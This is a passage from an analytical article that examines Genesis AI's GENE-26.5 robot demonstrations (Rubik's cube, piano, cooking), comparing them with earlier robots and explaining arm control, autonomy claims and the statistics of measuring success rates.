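| Other tasks with the same weights | None | Six, including cooking and pipetting |
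| Success rate | 20% on the harder scramble, 60% on the easier one | Not reported |

OpenAI's robot learned without human demonstrations and had a published failure rate. GENE-26.5 follows instructions given in words and can do other tasks. In its research post and press release, Genesis AI gives no success rate or solving time for the cube, or the number of turns the scramble needed. The video shows that the robot can solve a cube, but without a success rate there is no basis for calling it more reliable than OpenAI's.

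Liang and colleagues reported a more recent benchmark in September 2026. Their hand succeeded at 99% of 300 separate quarter turns and took an average of 137 seconds to solve a cube, including picking it up and putting it down. They used a 2×2×2 cube, which has only 3.7 million arrangements, with printed markers to help the cameras. In nine of the ten solves, the robot put the cube on a table to change its grip, whereas Genesis AI describes its own solve as "continuous in-air manipulation".

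The researchers also tested a basic flow-matching network, which succeeded at 80% of turns and nearly always failed by running out of time rather than dropping the cube. The rate rose to 93% when they gave the network the cube's position relative to each fingertip, and to 99% when they also trained it to predict how the contact forces, the turning layer and the fingers would change over the next second. They used 435 successful demonstrations of two kinds of turn. Genesis AI gives a general figure of fewer than 200 episodes for most short skills. That would be remarkably low if it covered all the turns of a full-sized cube, but the company gives no separate figure for this task.

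### Whether it was the first

Genesis AI writes that, to the best of its knowledge, this is the first time that "a general-purpose bimanual robotic system can solve a Rubik's Cube". The company does not claim to have beaten the speed records set by purpose-built machines. In April 2025, according to DOGOnews, students at Purdue University set a record of 0.103 seconds with a machine that locks the cube in a fitted case and turns its faces with six motors. Qué!'s *Un robot resuelve el cubo Rubik en 0,081 segundos* (2026) reported in December 2026 that Mitsubishi Electric had retaken the record with a time of 0.081 seconds, and that the strength of the cube was now the limit.

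A fitted case removes most of the handling problem, because the machine can't drop the cube and every motor is in line with its face. This is presumably why Genesis AI sets aside robots with "specially-designed mechanical fixtures" when it discusses earlier work. Some two-armed robots needed similar help. Katabarwa's Baxter placed the cube in a carriage that held it while one arm turned a face. Katabarwa also mentions a Berkeley student project that used an oversized cube. Yang and colleagues describe a two-armed robot from 2007 with trough-shaped fingers that fitted the cube's corners.

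Other two-armed robots solved the cube without such help. In Yang, Lancaster and Smith's *Prospects for Combining Task and Motion Planning*, the PR2 solves a cube from any starting position with its two grippers. It was fitted with touch-range sensors, but nothing else held the cube in place. The robot inspected the faces with a camera, used Kociemba's algorithm to choose the moves and corrected its grip as it went. It took seven to eight minutes to make 20 turns, but it did what Genesis AI describes as a first.

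The PR2 was not the only robot to do this. Schaff, in *Solving Rubik's Cubes with Baxter!*, describes a Baxter that found cubes on a table, scanned them and solved them at a Chicago museum in 2019. *Baxter Rubik's Cube*, another account of the project, confirms that the robot used both grippers and could start from any scramble. Electronics360's *Dual arm Yaskawa robot solves a 3x3 Rubik's Cube* (2020) reports that a two-armed Yaskawa industrial robot solved a standard cube for the Guinness World Records Museum. A Kawasaki robot at a Detroit trade show may have done it much earlier. SCHMIDTG (1995), in a mailing list post titled *Rubik's Robot*, described it solving cubes with two grippers and no table, but the writer had missed the show and was passing on someone else's account.

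Whether Genesis AI was first therefore depends on what "general-purpose" means. OpenAI used the term for hardware that wasn't custom-built for one task. By that definition, Genesis AI's claim is wrong, because the PR2 and Baxter were designed for many kinds of work. The claim would still be wrong if robots with special fixtures were excluded, because the PR2 had none.

The claim is much stronger if the software must also be general-purpose. The PR2 followed rules that its developers had written for turning cubes, which would not have helped it crack an egg. GENE-26.5 used the same weights to solve the cube and to crack an egg. Genesis AI may well be the first to have solved a Rubik's cube with two robot hands and a learned model that also does unrelated manual tasks.

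## Piano playing and the arm controller

Genesis AI trained a separate network for the piano instead of using the shared one that solved the cube. The training used reinforcement learning in simulation, guided by human demonstrations. The company's research post presents the two piano clips as a "Control Stack Stress Test". The control stack is the software and electronics between an intended movement and the motors. Fast music strains it because the robot must hit each key at an exact moment, and listeners can hear a wrong note or a mistimed one.

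In its press release, Genesis AI still listed piano playing among GENE-26.5's skills and described it as "at a human level". The research post counts the piano network as part of the "GENE model family", which may be why the press release included it.

### Learning a piece in simulation

Genesis AI says it followed a piano environment from earlier work but does not name it. The most likely candidate is the open-source environment from *RoboPianist* (Zakka, Wu and colleagues, 2023), because most later research builds on it. In that environment, two simulated hands play an 88-key keyboard. Each key is a hinge with a spring and sounds when it is within half a degree of its lowest position.

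The music comes from a MIDI file, a standard digital format that lists when each note starts and stops. Software divides the piece into steps of a twentieth of a second and marks which of the 88 keys should be down at each step. The policy (a network that chooses actions) receives the angles of the hand joints, the position of every key, the keys that should be down now and in the steps ahead, and the fingers that should press them. The input includes upcoming keys because a hand has to start moving toward a distant key before the note is due. Unlike GENE-26.5, the policy receives no camera images. It outputs 44 joint targets and a setting for the sustain pedal.

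The policy learns by trying to earn a high reward at each step. The main part of the reward is for pressing the right keys and no others:

$$r_{\text{key}} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} g_i + \frac{1}{2}\,(1-w)$$

Here $K$ is the number of keys that should be down, $g_i$ runs from almost 0 for an untouched key to 1 for a fully pressed one, and $w$ is 1 if any wrong key sounds and 0 otherwise. A perfect attempt at a two-note chord scores 1. An attempt that gets both notes right but also hits a wrong key scores 0.5, about what the hand would get for doing nothing.

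The penalty for pressing five wrong keys was no larger than for pressing one. Zakka and colleagues found this crucial, because otherwise the policy became too cautious and hovered above the keyboard without playing. They also gave a small penalty for using energy and a reward for keeping each finger close to its assigned key. Without this fingering reward, the policy learned essentially nothing.

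Genesis AI does not explain how human demonstrations guided its training. In *Expressive Robotic Pianist*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used demonstrations to shape the robot hand's posture. They located 21 points on the hands of pianists in YouTube videos and gave the robot extra reward when its fingers matched the pianists' arrangement. Without this guidance, the robot curled its fingers tightly and moved its wrist instead of passing its thumb under its fingers, which made it miss notes. Recordings from Genesis AI's glove could serve the same purpose.

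### Moving to a real piano

Researchers usually measure accuracy at the piano with the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision $P$ is the share of pressed keys that were correct, and recall $R$ is the share of required keys that the robot pressed:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a piece has 100 notes and the robot plays 90 of them plus 30 wrong ones, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.9 and its F1 score is about 0.82. Zakka and colleagues reported an average F1 score of 0.79 on 12 pieces in simulation.

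A policy that plays the piano well in simulation can fail badly on a real one. In *HandelBot*, Xie, Qi and Sadigh (2026) ran such a policy on a two-handed robot with live sensor feedback, and it scored between 0.05 and 0.29 on five songs. The fingers overshot their keys or pressed so hard that they got stuck. The robot did better when it replayed the simulated movements without sensor feedback, perhaps because its reactions to the feedback had been adding to its errors.

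Xie and colleagues then corrected the movements on the real piano. If a finger struck a key to the left of its target, their software shifted the finger to the right and tried again, with smaller shifts each time. A second network learned further small corrections, using the piano's record of the keys pressed to calculate its reward. The full method scored 1.8 times as high as the replayed movements and reached 0.81 on *Twinkle Twinkle*. The robot used only three fingers on each hand, and the arms followed a script.

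Improving the simulator is another option. In *Learning to Play Piano in the Real World* (Zeulner, Crämer and colleagues, 2025), researchers recorded a real hand opening and closing, then adjusted the simulated motors to match. They also varied the friction, the key springs and the height of the piano during training, much as OpenAI did with its simulated cubes. Simulated fingers sometimes sank into a key and triggered the one next to it, which did not happen on the real keyboard, so they added thin walls between the simulated keys. This cut the drop in F1 score between simulation and reality from 11.2% to 6.8%.

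| | Hands | Music | F1 in simulation | F1 on a real piano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeulner and colleagues | One, with three fingers in use | Four simple songs and a scale | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Xie and colleagues | Two, with three fingers in use on each | Five well-known songs | Not given | 0.81 on *Twinkle Twinkle* |
| Liang and colleagues | One, with five fingers | Pieces from Grade 1 to Grade 7 | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.95, depending on the piece |
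| Genesis AI | Not specified | *Ferris Wheel* and a clip of *Rush E* | Not reported | Not reported |

Liang and colleagues have the strongest results in the table, but their policy took its observations from a simulation running alongside the real robot, so it could not detect when the real hand missed a key. Genesis AI hasn't said whether its policy received information from the real piano or how the company corrected errors there.

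F1 scores can also make the playing seem better than it sounds. If a robot starts a one-second note a tenth of a second late, the right key is still down for 90% of the note. In *CANTABILE*, Kim, Choi and Im (2026) retrained the RoboPianist policy on 51 pieces in simulation. The retrained policy scored 0.78 for having the right keys down, but 0.50 when each note had to start in the correct twentieth of a second.

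### *Ferris Wheel* and *Rush E*

*Rush E* is a piano piece and internet joke that the YouTube channel Sheet Music Boss published in 2018. It opens by repeating the note E over and over, and later has more simultaneous notes than two hands can play, so pianists perform simplified versions. The technology site KOCPC described it as notoriously difficult. Genesis AI filmed only a clip of it and does not say which arrangement the robot played. The company also doesn't name the composer or arrangement of *Ferris Wheel*.

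The reported tempo is about 130 beats per minute, but Notebookcheck gave it as 130 keystrokes per minute. Beats must be right, because 130 keystrokes per minute is only about one every half second, too slow to fit the press release's description of "ultra-fast". A beat often contains several notes. At four notes to a beat, 130 beats per minute would be 520 notes per minute, or one about every 115 milliseconds. It is unclear whether the tempo applies to both pieces.

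At that speed, even a careful listener could miss many errors, especially in a dense passage they don't know well. A robot with an F1 score of 0.95, the best in the table for a real piano, might miss one note in 20 and add one wrong note for every 19 correct ones. It would then miss a note about every 2.3 seconds and hit a wrong one just as often. If Genesis AI used a digital piano, which can record every key press, it could easily have produced an accuracy score.

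The claim that the robot plays "at a human level" would also require evidence about loudness and phrasing. Liang and colleagues asked 125 people to rank four recordings of *Für Elise*, two by people and two by robots. Untrained listeners showed no significant preference between the better robot and the people, but the 24 trained pianists clearly ranked the people higher. Only half of the better robot's notes were in the right loudness band. Genesis AI has published no listening test. Its robot may well have matched good pianists for speed in these clips, but speed is where a machine has the greatest natural advantage.

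### How the arm controller works

A piano policy sets target positions for the joints, and a faster program called a controller moves the joints toward them. In RoboPianist, the policy sets new targets every 50 milliseconds, and the controller recalculates the forces every 2 milliseconds. Genesis AI's arm controller also runs every 2 milliseconds, or 500 times a second. If its piano policy runs at the same rate as RoboPianist's, the controller can correct the arm 25 times before the next target arrives.

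In each cycle, a controller of this type reads the angle and speed of every arm joint, compares them with the targets, calculates how hard each motor should turn, and sends the commands. Genesis AI runs both arms on one industrial network with synchronised clocks, which helps the two hands keep time together. It also reserves parts of the computer's processor for this work and uses a version of Linux designed to meet strict deadlines. An ordinary operating system might interrupt the controller for several milliseconds to run other tasks.

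The calculation uses impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring and a shock absorber connected it to its target. In the usual form, the torque $\tau$ on a joint is

$$\tau = K\,(q_d - q) + D\,(\dot q_d - \dot q)$$

where $q$ is the joint's angle, $q_d$ is the target angle, and the dots denote speeds. $K$ is the stiffness of the imaginary spring and $D$ the strength of the shock absorber. Real controllers add a term to hold up the arm's weight.

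The spring limits how hard the arm pushes when something gets in its way. If the target is five millimetres below the point where a piano key stops, and the stiffness at the hand is one newton per millimetre, the arm presses with a steady five newtons. A controller designed to remove every position error might keep pushing harder and jam a finger against the keyboard.

The speed target helps the arm keep up with a moving goal. Without it, the shock absorber resists all movement, including movement the policy has asked for. At a steady speed $v$, the joint then trails its target by an angle $e$ for which the two forces balance:

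$$K\,e = D\,v, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{e}{v} = \frac{D}{K}$$

The delay in seconds is the damping $D$ divided by the stiffness $K$. With a stiffness of 100 newton-metres per radian and a damping setting of 8, the joint would lag its target by 80 milliseconds. If the controller also receives the correct target speed, damping acts only on the difference between the target and actual speeds, and this part of the delay disappears. Genesis AI's controller accepts speed targets, but the company does not say whether the lack of them caused the problem with the supplier's version. Slow communication or heavy filtering could cause a similar delay.

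### What the measurements mean at the keyboard

Genesis AI compared its controller with the supplier's in two tests. In the first, the arm traced a circle 15 centimetres across in four seconds. In the second, a single joint followed a target that moved smoothly back and forth. The last column of the table compares the results with the width of a standard white key, 22.5 millimetres, and with the 115 milliseconds between fast notes.

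| | Supplier's controller | Genesis AI's controller | Share of key width or time between notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error on the circle | About 20 mm | About 2 mm | 89%, down to 9% |
| Delay in following the joint target | About 80 ms | 9 ms, or about 3 ms when tuned | 70%, down to 8% or 3% |

An error of 20 millimetres, if it were all sideways, would put a finger almost in the middle of the next key. The width of the fingertip also reduces the margin for error. Liang and colleagues' robot has fingertips 14 millimetres wide, which leaves just over four millimetres on either side of a centred finger. An arm error of two millimetres would use nearly half of that, and the rest would have to cover errors in the fingers and in the position of the piano.

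In the circle test, however, the hand moved at only about 12 centimetres per second. To leap an octave (seven white keys, or about 16 centimetres) between two fast notes, it would have to average 1.4 metres per second, nearly 12 times as fast. The arm that Liang and colleagues used reaches about one metre per second, which they say limits it in pieces with rapid octave leaps. Genesis AI does not report the error at such speeds, so the two-millimetre figure may not hold in the hardest bars of *Rush E*.

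A constant delay would matter less than the table suggests, because the music is known in advance and software could send every command 80 milliseconds early to keep the notes on time. Irregular delays are harder to correct and would spoil the rhythm. A long delay also makes feedback less useful. If the policy chose new targets every 50 milliseconds and the arm ran 80 milliseconds late, the policy would choose each target before the arm had responded to the previous one.

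Genesis AI's more important reason for reducing the delay was to use its recordings of people more directly, in cooking and pipetting as much as in piano playing. When an operator steers a robot to record training data, the data already includes the arm's delay. If the operator learns to move early to compensate, a network trained on those commands can learn to do the same. A recording of a person's bare hand contains no such correction, so if the arm follows that movement late and two centimetres off course, the robot will miss the egg even when the network's prediction is perfect.

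These measurements all describe the arms, but the fingers do most of the work in playing the piano. A hand can play five neighbouring white keys with little arm movement. Each finger has its own motors, and Genesis AI has published no delay or tracking error for them. If the fingers took 50 milliseconds to respond, the robot as a whole would still be slow despite an arm delay of three milliseconds.

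Repeated notes are especially demanding for the fingers because each key has to rise before it can sound again. Liang and colleagues put the human limit at about four strikes a second, while their robot hand manages ten. A single finger repeating one key every 115 milliseconds would need to strike it nearly nine times a second, though two fingers could alternate. Notebookcheck observed that the Genesis robot's fingers moved somewhat faster at the piano than in the other tasks, but it gave no measurement.

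### Whether a new piece takes an hour

Notebookcheck also reported that the robot can learn a new piece in about an hour. According to Outlook Business' *Can Robots Really Cook & Play Piano Like Humans?*, the claim came from Zhou's interview with Business Insider, in which he said the team had used human and robot training data together. Neither outlet explains what the hour covers, which could be computing time, practice on the real piano, or the whole process from sheet music to performance. The claim is easy to confuse with the research post's figure of under an hour of robot data for most hard skills, but the piano policy learned in simulation.

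An hour of computing is believable. Training a RoboPianist policy took about five hours per piece on the hardware of the time, and Zeulner and colleagues needed three hours and 20 minutes. RoboPianist's five million training steps amount to 69 hours of playing. A simulator has to run 69 times faster than real time to fit that into one hour, which is not difficult when it can run many copies of the piano at once. Genesis AI began by building a fast simulator, so it was well placed to do this.

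Practice on the real robot can also be short. Xie and colleagues spent 30 minutes to an hour on each song, after training in simulation. USC Viterbi's *A Robot Hand That Taught Itself to Play Piano* (2026) describes a hand with four tendon-driven fingers that learned to play by ear from very little data. Zhou's hour would be much more impressive if it included collecting human demonstrations, choosing the fingering, training the policy and correcting it on the real piano, but the company has not given enough detail to tell whether it did.

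The hour probably covers only one piece. A trained pianist can often play a simple new piece at sight, while policies of this kind usually have to be trained again. When Zakka and colleagues trained one policy on several pieces by reinforcement learning, its F1 score on *Für Elise* fell from about 0.7 with one piece to almost zero with 16. Training a network to imitate the single-piece policies worked better, but on unfamiliar music it still did far worse than a policy trained for the piece. Kim and colleagues mention a later system, OmniPianist, that uses flow matching to play many pieces with one network, so Genesis AI might eventually be able to add the piano to its shared model.

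The time also means little without an accuracy score. Xie and colleagues' robot practised *Für Elise* for an hour on a real piano, but its left hand still had trouble with large jumps.

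## How fast and how independently the robot worked

At the piano the robot had to keep up with the music, but in the other tasks it could set its own pace, and it was slower than a person. Zhou put it at roughly 60 to 70% of human speed. He also told Business Insider that the robot performed the tasks at an "efficiency, speed, and performance similar to a human". The Lifeboat Foundation's *Meet The AI Robot That Can Cook Meals, Solve Rubik's Cubes* includes both statements side by side. "Similar" is generous, because at 60 to 70% of human speed a task takes 43 to 67% longer.

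### A slow robot in real time

The "1x speed" caption means that the video plays in real time, not that the robot works as fast as a person. Zhou's percentage compares the robot's speed with a person's.

The cooking run lasts about four minutes. If the robot works at 60% to 70% of human speed, a person would do the same work in about 2.4 to 2.8 minutes.

This assumes that the percentage applies to the whole run. Eggs set at the same rate whoever is cooking, so if the robot spent one of its four minutes waiting for them, a person could shorten only the other three and would need 2.8 to 3.1 minutes in total. The comparison also depends on the person, because a professional cook dices a tomato much faster than most engineers do. Zhou gives the figure without describing the person or the measurement, so it is best read as a rough estimate.

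Because the video plays at its original speed, viewers can at least time the robot themselves. If it were sped up to 1.5x, the four-minute cooking run would last two minutes and 40 seconds, and a robot working at 65% of human speed would seem to work at 98%.

The robot's slow pace is more likely to come from its practice data than from its motors. Operators tend to steer robots cautiously, and a network that imitates them learns their pace along with their movements. The motors probably don't limit its speed, since Notebookcheck saw the fingers move faster at the piano than in the other tasks, and the arm controller responds within milliseconds. Genesis AI may also have kept the robot slow on purpose to avoid mistakes.

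### What a slower robot is worth

At four minutes a meal, the robot could start 15 breakfasts an hour, while a person who took 2.4 to 2.8 minutes could make 21 to 25 at the same stove.

On a production line, one slow station holds up all the others. Suppose every worker on a line needs 60 seconds per part, and a robot takes over one station at 60% of human speed. The robot needs 100 seconds per part, so the line's output falls from 60 parts an hour to 36. The factory could add a second robot at that station, but it would then have to buy two robots to replace one worker.

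Failures also slow the robot down. A step that succeeds about half the time, like the egg crack, takes about two attempts on average. At 65% of human speed, the robot would complete that step at about a third of a person's rate, not counting the time someone spends cleaning up.

A robot can make up for low speed by working longer. If a person does seven hours of actual work in a shift, a robot at 60% of human speed needs 11 hours and 40 minutes to do as much, and one at 70% needs ten hours. A robot that ran for 20 hours a day would do the work of nearly two shifts. This suits a laboratory that can leave samples out in the evening and collect the results in the morning, but not a café, where most customers want their food at about the same time. Running the robot overnight also costs more if the owner has to pay somebody to stand beside it.

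Other companies' robots have begun to show this kind of endurance. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, seven robots from the local company Ai² Robotics served drinks to journalists for seven days in a row (People's Daily Online, *Tech innovator advances embodied intelligence with productivity-oriented robots*, 2026). Serving drinks is far easier than cracking eggs, but a week of it tests endurance much better than a four-minute video does. *Genesis AI raises $500m at a $3.5bn valuation for its Eno robot* (Dina, 2026) quotes Zhou that month as also wanting a robot that "works reliably in the real world, day after day".

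### Four meanings of "autonomous"

Genesis AI uses "autonomous" to mean that nobody steered the robot. Viewers could easily think it also means that the robot had never practised the task, decided for itself what to do next, or could do the same in their own kitchens. A machine can have one of these abilities without the others. A dishwasher, for example, runs without an operator but doesn't decide what to wash.

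| | Cooking | Pipetting | Rubik's cube | Piano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did a person steer the robot? | No | No | No | No |
| Had it trained on this task? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, separately and in simulation |
| Did it choose the steps itself? | Not stated | Not stated | No, a solver chose the turns | No, the music set the notes |
| Can it cope with a new place or an unexpected failure? | Not stated | Not stated | Partly, because the solver can respond to a wrong turn | Not stated |

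The information about whether anyone was steering the robot comes from the company's captions. A run that was autonomous in this sense could still have involved a good deal of human help. For example, someone may have set out the ingredients and put the pipette in its usual place beforehand, then stood by with an emergency stop.

Genesis AI said the runs were not zero-shot, according to Particle.news' *Genesis AI Debuts Robotic Model GENE-26.5*. To train the robot to crack eggs, people wearing the sensor gloves and head-mounted cameras performed the task hundreds of times, the company told TechRadar.

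In all four tasks, a network chose the robot's movements, such as which finger to bend and how far. It is less clear whether the robot also chose its own steps, such as using the egg before the whisk. As with the smoothie, Genesis AI does not say whether the robot received one instruction or many.

Even if the robot was given only a single instruction, it could have been following a fixed order learned from its training examples. A simple test would be to crack the eggs into the bowl before the robot starts. A robot working towards a finished meal would pick up the whisk, while one following a memorised order would reach for an egg. The difference matters less for pipetting, because laboratories usually want the same order every time.

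An unfamiliar kitchen might have a higher worktop, a differently shaped salt mill, or sunlight falling across the cutting board. A human cook would soon adjust to these differences, but they would test the robot. Genesis AI has not said whether it filmed the cooking run anywhere other than where the robot had practised, or what the robot does if it drops the whisk.

### Where press accounts went wrong

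Some journalists gave the robot too much credit. RoboHorizon's *Genesis AI's New Robot Brain Cooks, Plays Piano With One Model* (2026) reported that the same model did everything "with no retraining". However, piano playing used a separate network, and the shared model had trained on each of the other tasks before filming. The phrase would be accurate if it meant only that the developers did not have to retrain the shared model between tasks such as cooking and pipetting.

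Outlook Business understated the robots' autonomy when it wrote that they were "still not fully autonomous" and needed separate training for specific tasks. The robots did need that training, but training before a run doesn't make the run itself any less autonomous.

According to *Genesis AI Debuts GENE-26.5 and Human-Like Hand*, a short summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, nobody controlled the robot remotely, but it had already practised each skill.

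### Tests in unfamiliar surroundings

Genesis AI has tested its models in new conditions, but its zero-shot results, which measure performance without any practice on the task, come from simulation. The tests in its research post covered a wide variety of tasks built on common skills and varied the lighting, the background, the objects and their arrangement, and the wording of the instructions. Each data point combined 200 set-ups and more than 150 hours of robot time. Models with more pre-training data had better zero-shot results. This supports the company's plan to keep collecting data, although simulated tests of common skills are very different from cooking a 20-step breakfast in an unfamiliar kitchen.

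The value of these tests depends on how well the simulator predicts performance on a real robot. Genesis AI's *The Role of Simulation in Scalable Robotics* (2026), published later in May, reports a direct check in which the company ran three models of different sizes on 14 tasks, with 200 episodes per task, both in simulation and on real hardware. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.90 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.93). A correlation of 1 would mean that real performance rose and fell exactly in line with simulated performance, and 0 would mean no such relationship.

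Success rates in simulation and on a real robot can be highly correlated but still differ. If three models succeed in 80%, 60% and 40% of simulated attempts but in 50%, 30% and 10% of real ones, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the best model fails half the time on a real robot.

Genesis AI also checked whether the simulator ranks models correctly, using a measure called mean maximum rank violation. If $R_i$ is the real success rate of model $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is 1 when the simulator puts models $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise, then for $N$ models

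$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\; w_{ij}\,\lvert R_i - R_j\rvert$$

If three models succeed 70%, 60% and 40% of the time in reality and the simulator ranks the second above the first, the models' largest ranking errors are 10, 10 and 0 percentage points, which average 6.7. Genesis AI's result was 0.017, or 1.7 points, so its simulator rarely ranked a clearly worse model above a better one.

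A typical evaluation covers hundreds of tasks and would occupy one robot and one operator for more than 200 hours, but the simulator finishes it in under half an hour. Developers can also change about ten kinds of conditions, such as the shape of an object or the angle of the light, to find out which change makes the robot fail. But a customer needs to know how often the robot will succeed in a particular building, which even a good ranking of models doesn't show.

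### Instant deployment as an aim

Genesis AI is aiming for "instant deployment", in which a robot could enter a new place and start useful work at once, with very little new data or manual tuning. The less practice a robot needs for each task, the sooner it can start work, and the company treats zero-shot work, which needs no practice, as the limit of this process. By this definition, a robot that needed a few minutes of practice would nearly qualify.

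GENE-26.5 needed more than that. By Zhou's figures, a job made up of 20 separate 30-second skills could take up to ten hours of robot data, plus 60 hours of human data if "a few hours" per skill means three. Similar skills might share some of this data, and the human recordings could come from staff doing their normal work. A factory could not expect useful work from the robot on the first morning, though it might accept the delay if the robot then worked for years.

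The press release is inconsistent about how much of this the company has already achieved. Genesis AI describes "advancing a future where robots can be instantly deployed", and Khosla says the technology is "poised" to enable this for customers. Elsewhere, the release says in the present tense that the robot's movement "generalizes reliably across complex physical tasks, use cases and environments". The research post supports only the more cautious wording, because the real-world tests it describes came after fine-tuning.

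The company repeated the ambition when it announced Eno in June, saying the robot would be able to reason, adapt to its surroundings and take on work beyond preset tasks. It planned to start production and first deployments at the end of the year, according to Sina's *谷歌前CEO支持的创企Genesis推出AI工业机器人* (2026). In mid-November it was still running small customer tests, but this doesn't prove that the robot learns slowly, because the company also had to organise manufacturing. Zhou told reporters he wanted an American supply chain and contract manufacturer in place before expanding more widely in Europe, according to 新浪财经.

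Generalist came closer to instant learning in August 2026, at least for short tasks. A person holding a pair of simple grippers performs a task of three to 12 seconds once, and the company's GEN-1.5 model then attempts it with the objects in new positions, without any change to its weights. Li reports that Generalist compares this to reminding the model of something it almost knows how to do. This is not quite zero-shot learning, because the robot needs one demonstration. Each task is also about as long as a single step in Genesis AI's cooking demonstration.

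## What the videos establish, and how other robots compare

If all nine captions are accurate, nobody steered the robot or sped up the film. In that case, the videos prove that one network can crack an egg, fit a pipette tip and wrap cables in tape, because a single success shows that a task is possible. Without information on how the company chose the takes, the videos reveal very little about how often the robot succeeds.

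### What one success can prove

If Genesis AI had announced a single attempt in advance and published whatever happened, a success would have been evidence against a very low success rate, because a robot that works 5% of the time would probably have failed. But if the company kept filming until a run worked, any robot that can do the task at all would eventually have produced the same video.

This matters even more for the seven tasks together. A robot that succeeded at each task half the time would get all seven right on the first take about once in 128 tries, so seven announced first takes would have been strong evidence of reliability. The company has not said how many takes it needed. Zhou's own figures make a first-take success unlikely for the cooking run.

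Counting trials gives a much better idea of the success rate. The usual calculation is the Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) applies to robot tests with ten trials each. If a robot succeeds in a share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent trials, the ends of the interval are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

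where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. That means that if many teams ran the same test, about 95% of their intervals would contain the robot's true rate. For the earlier example of 11 eggs cracked out of 20, the formula gives 0.54 plus or minus 0.20, which is where the range of 34% to 74% came from.

| Successes | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 24% to 76% |
| 11 of 20 | 55% | 34% to 74% |
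| 55 of 100 | 55% | 45% to 64% |
| 110 of 200 | 55% | 48% to 62% |

A robot that succeeds in 20 out of 20 trials could still have a true success rate as low as 83%, according to *Physical AI*. *RoboLab* (2026) and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) both recommend about 100 trials per task, which reduces the margin of error to roughly ten percentage points either way. Comparing two robots takes more trials. *Physical AI* calculates that a laboratory needs about 356 per robot to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70%.

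Showing that a robot works at least 99% of the time takes about 300 successes in a row, because a robot just below that level would have only about a 5% chance of such a streak. Repeating a 12-second step 300 times, the average length in the cooking run, would take an hour of robot time. Repeating the whole four-minute meal would take 20 hours, not counting cleanup.

Researchers can save some of this effort with a sequential test, in which they check the results as they come in and stop once the evidence is strong enough. *Physical AI* describes one that cuts the number of trials by up to 32%. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the idea to scores more detailed than pass or fail. This would suit the cooking run, where a robot that fails at the last of 20 steps is clearly better than one that fails at the second.

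*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) takes another approach, combining a few real trials with many simulated ones. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that one such method needs up to a quarter fewer real trials when simulated and real results agree closely, but no fewer when they are unrelated.

### What a reader would need to know

A trial count is only part of what a customer would want before relying on the robot.

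| Information | Why it matters | What Genesis AI has disclosed about the filmed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trials and successes | They show how precise a success rate is | Approximate rates for cooking steps, without trial counts |
| Definition of success | It decides whether shell in the bowl counts as a failure | Not stated |
| Variety of settings | A rate measured on one worktop may not hold on another | Not stated |
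| Failures | A dropped cube costs less than a burst egg | The egg crack and the knife transfer fail most often |
| Human interventions | Help from a person can hide failures | No steering during the filmed runs |

Human interventions are easy to overlook. If a robot finishes 95 of 100 tasks, but in 20 of the 95 an assistant pushed a fallen object back into reach, its success rate is 95% with an assistant and 75% without one. A laboratory that wants to run the robot overnight with nobody there needs to know the 75% rate.

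Such omissions are common in robotics. *Physical AI* cites a review that found poor reporting of trial counts, starting conditions, success criteria and failures across robot learning. RoboArena, a project in which seven institutions compared robot models over thousands of runs, reported neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per model, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*. But Genesis AI promised in its press release to do manual work "reliably, at scale". Most academic papers make no such promise, and it needs more evidence than a claim that something is possible.

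### The tests Genesis AI did publish

The main systematic tests were run in simulation, where networks with more pre-training data did better on tasks they had not practised. Genesis AI estimates that the same tests would have taken 2,700 hours in the real world, or almost four months with one robot running day and night. The networks had never trained on simulated data, so they could not have done better by learning the simulator's quirks.

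This result is good evidence that collecting more data helps, but the tests did not include the filmed tasks and probably used much shorter runs. The company wrote later that month that a typical evaluation has tens of thousands of episodes and would take just over 200 hours on a real robot. If there were 20,000 episodes, each would last about 36 seconds. The cooking run lasts nearly seven times as long.

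On May 27, Genesis AI published the follow-up it had promised in the research post, on how well simulation predicts real results. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.90, which implies that the simulator accounts for about 81% (0.90 squared) of the variation in real performance. At the lower end of the confidence interval, 0.74, it would account for only 55%.

The check also shows that the company can measure success on real robots. It ran 200 real episodes for each of 14 tasks, for a total of 2,800, or 8,400 if each of the three models did all of them. With 200 trials, the margin of error on a success rate is at most about seven percentage points, which is good by the field's standards. The company does not identify any of the 14 tasks as one of those filmed.

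It is also unclear which hand the robot used in this check. Genesis AI's simulator includes the Wuji and Sharpa hands, the company's own hand and a simple gripper called Pika. (Including the Wuji Hand fits the view that it appears in the videos.) If the robot used a gripper for most of the 14 tasks, the correlation could be weaker for five-fingered hands, because more fingers make more contacts that the simulator must model accurately.

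Robot companies need such tests partly because a model can predict each movement well from a recording and still fail on a robot, where a small error changes the camera images it receives next. Genesis AI also scored the three models by how closely their predicted movements matched recorded ones, and these scores did not reflect the differences in real performance.

The company also changes one condition at a time, such as the lighting, the camera position or the wording of the instruction, and calculates how much of its normal performance a model keeps:

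$$\text{robustness} = \frac{\text{performance under the changed condition}}{\text{performance under normal conditions}}$$

A model that drops from 80% to 60% in dim light has a robustness of 0.75. One that drops from 20% to 18% has a robustness of 0.90, even though it is far worse in both conditions. A customer would therefore need the success rates as well as the ratio.

### Reliability on short, repeated tasks

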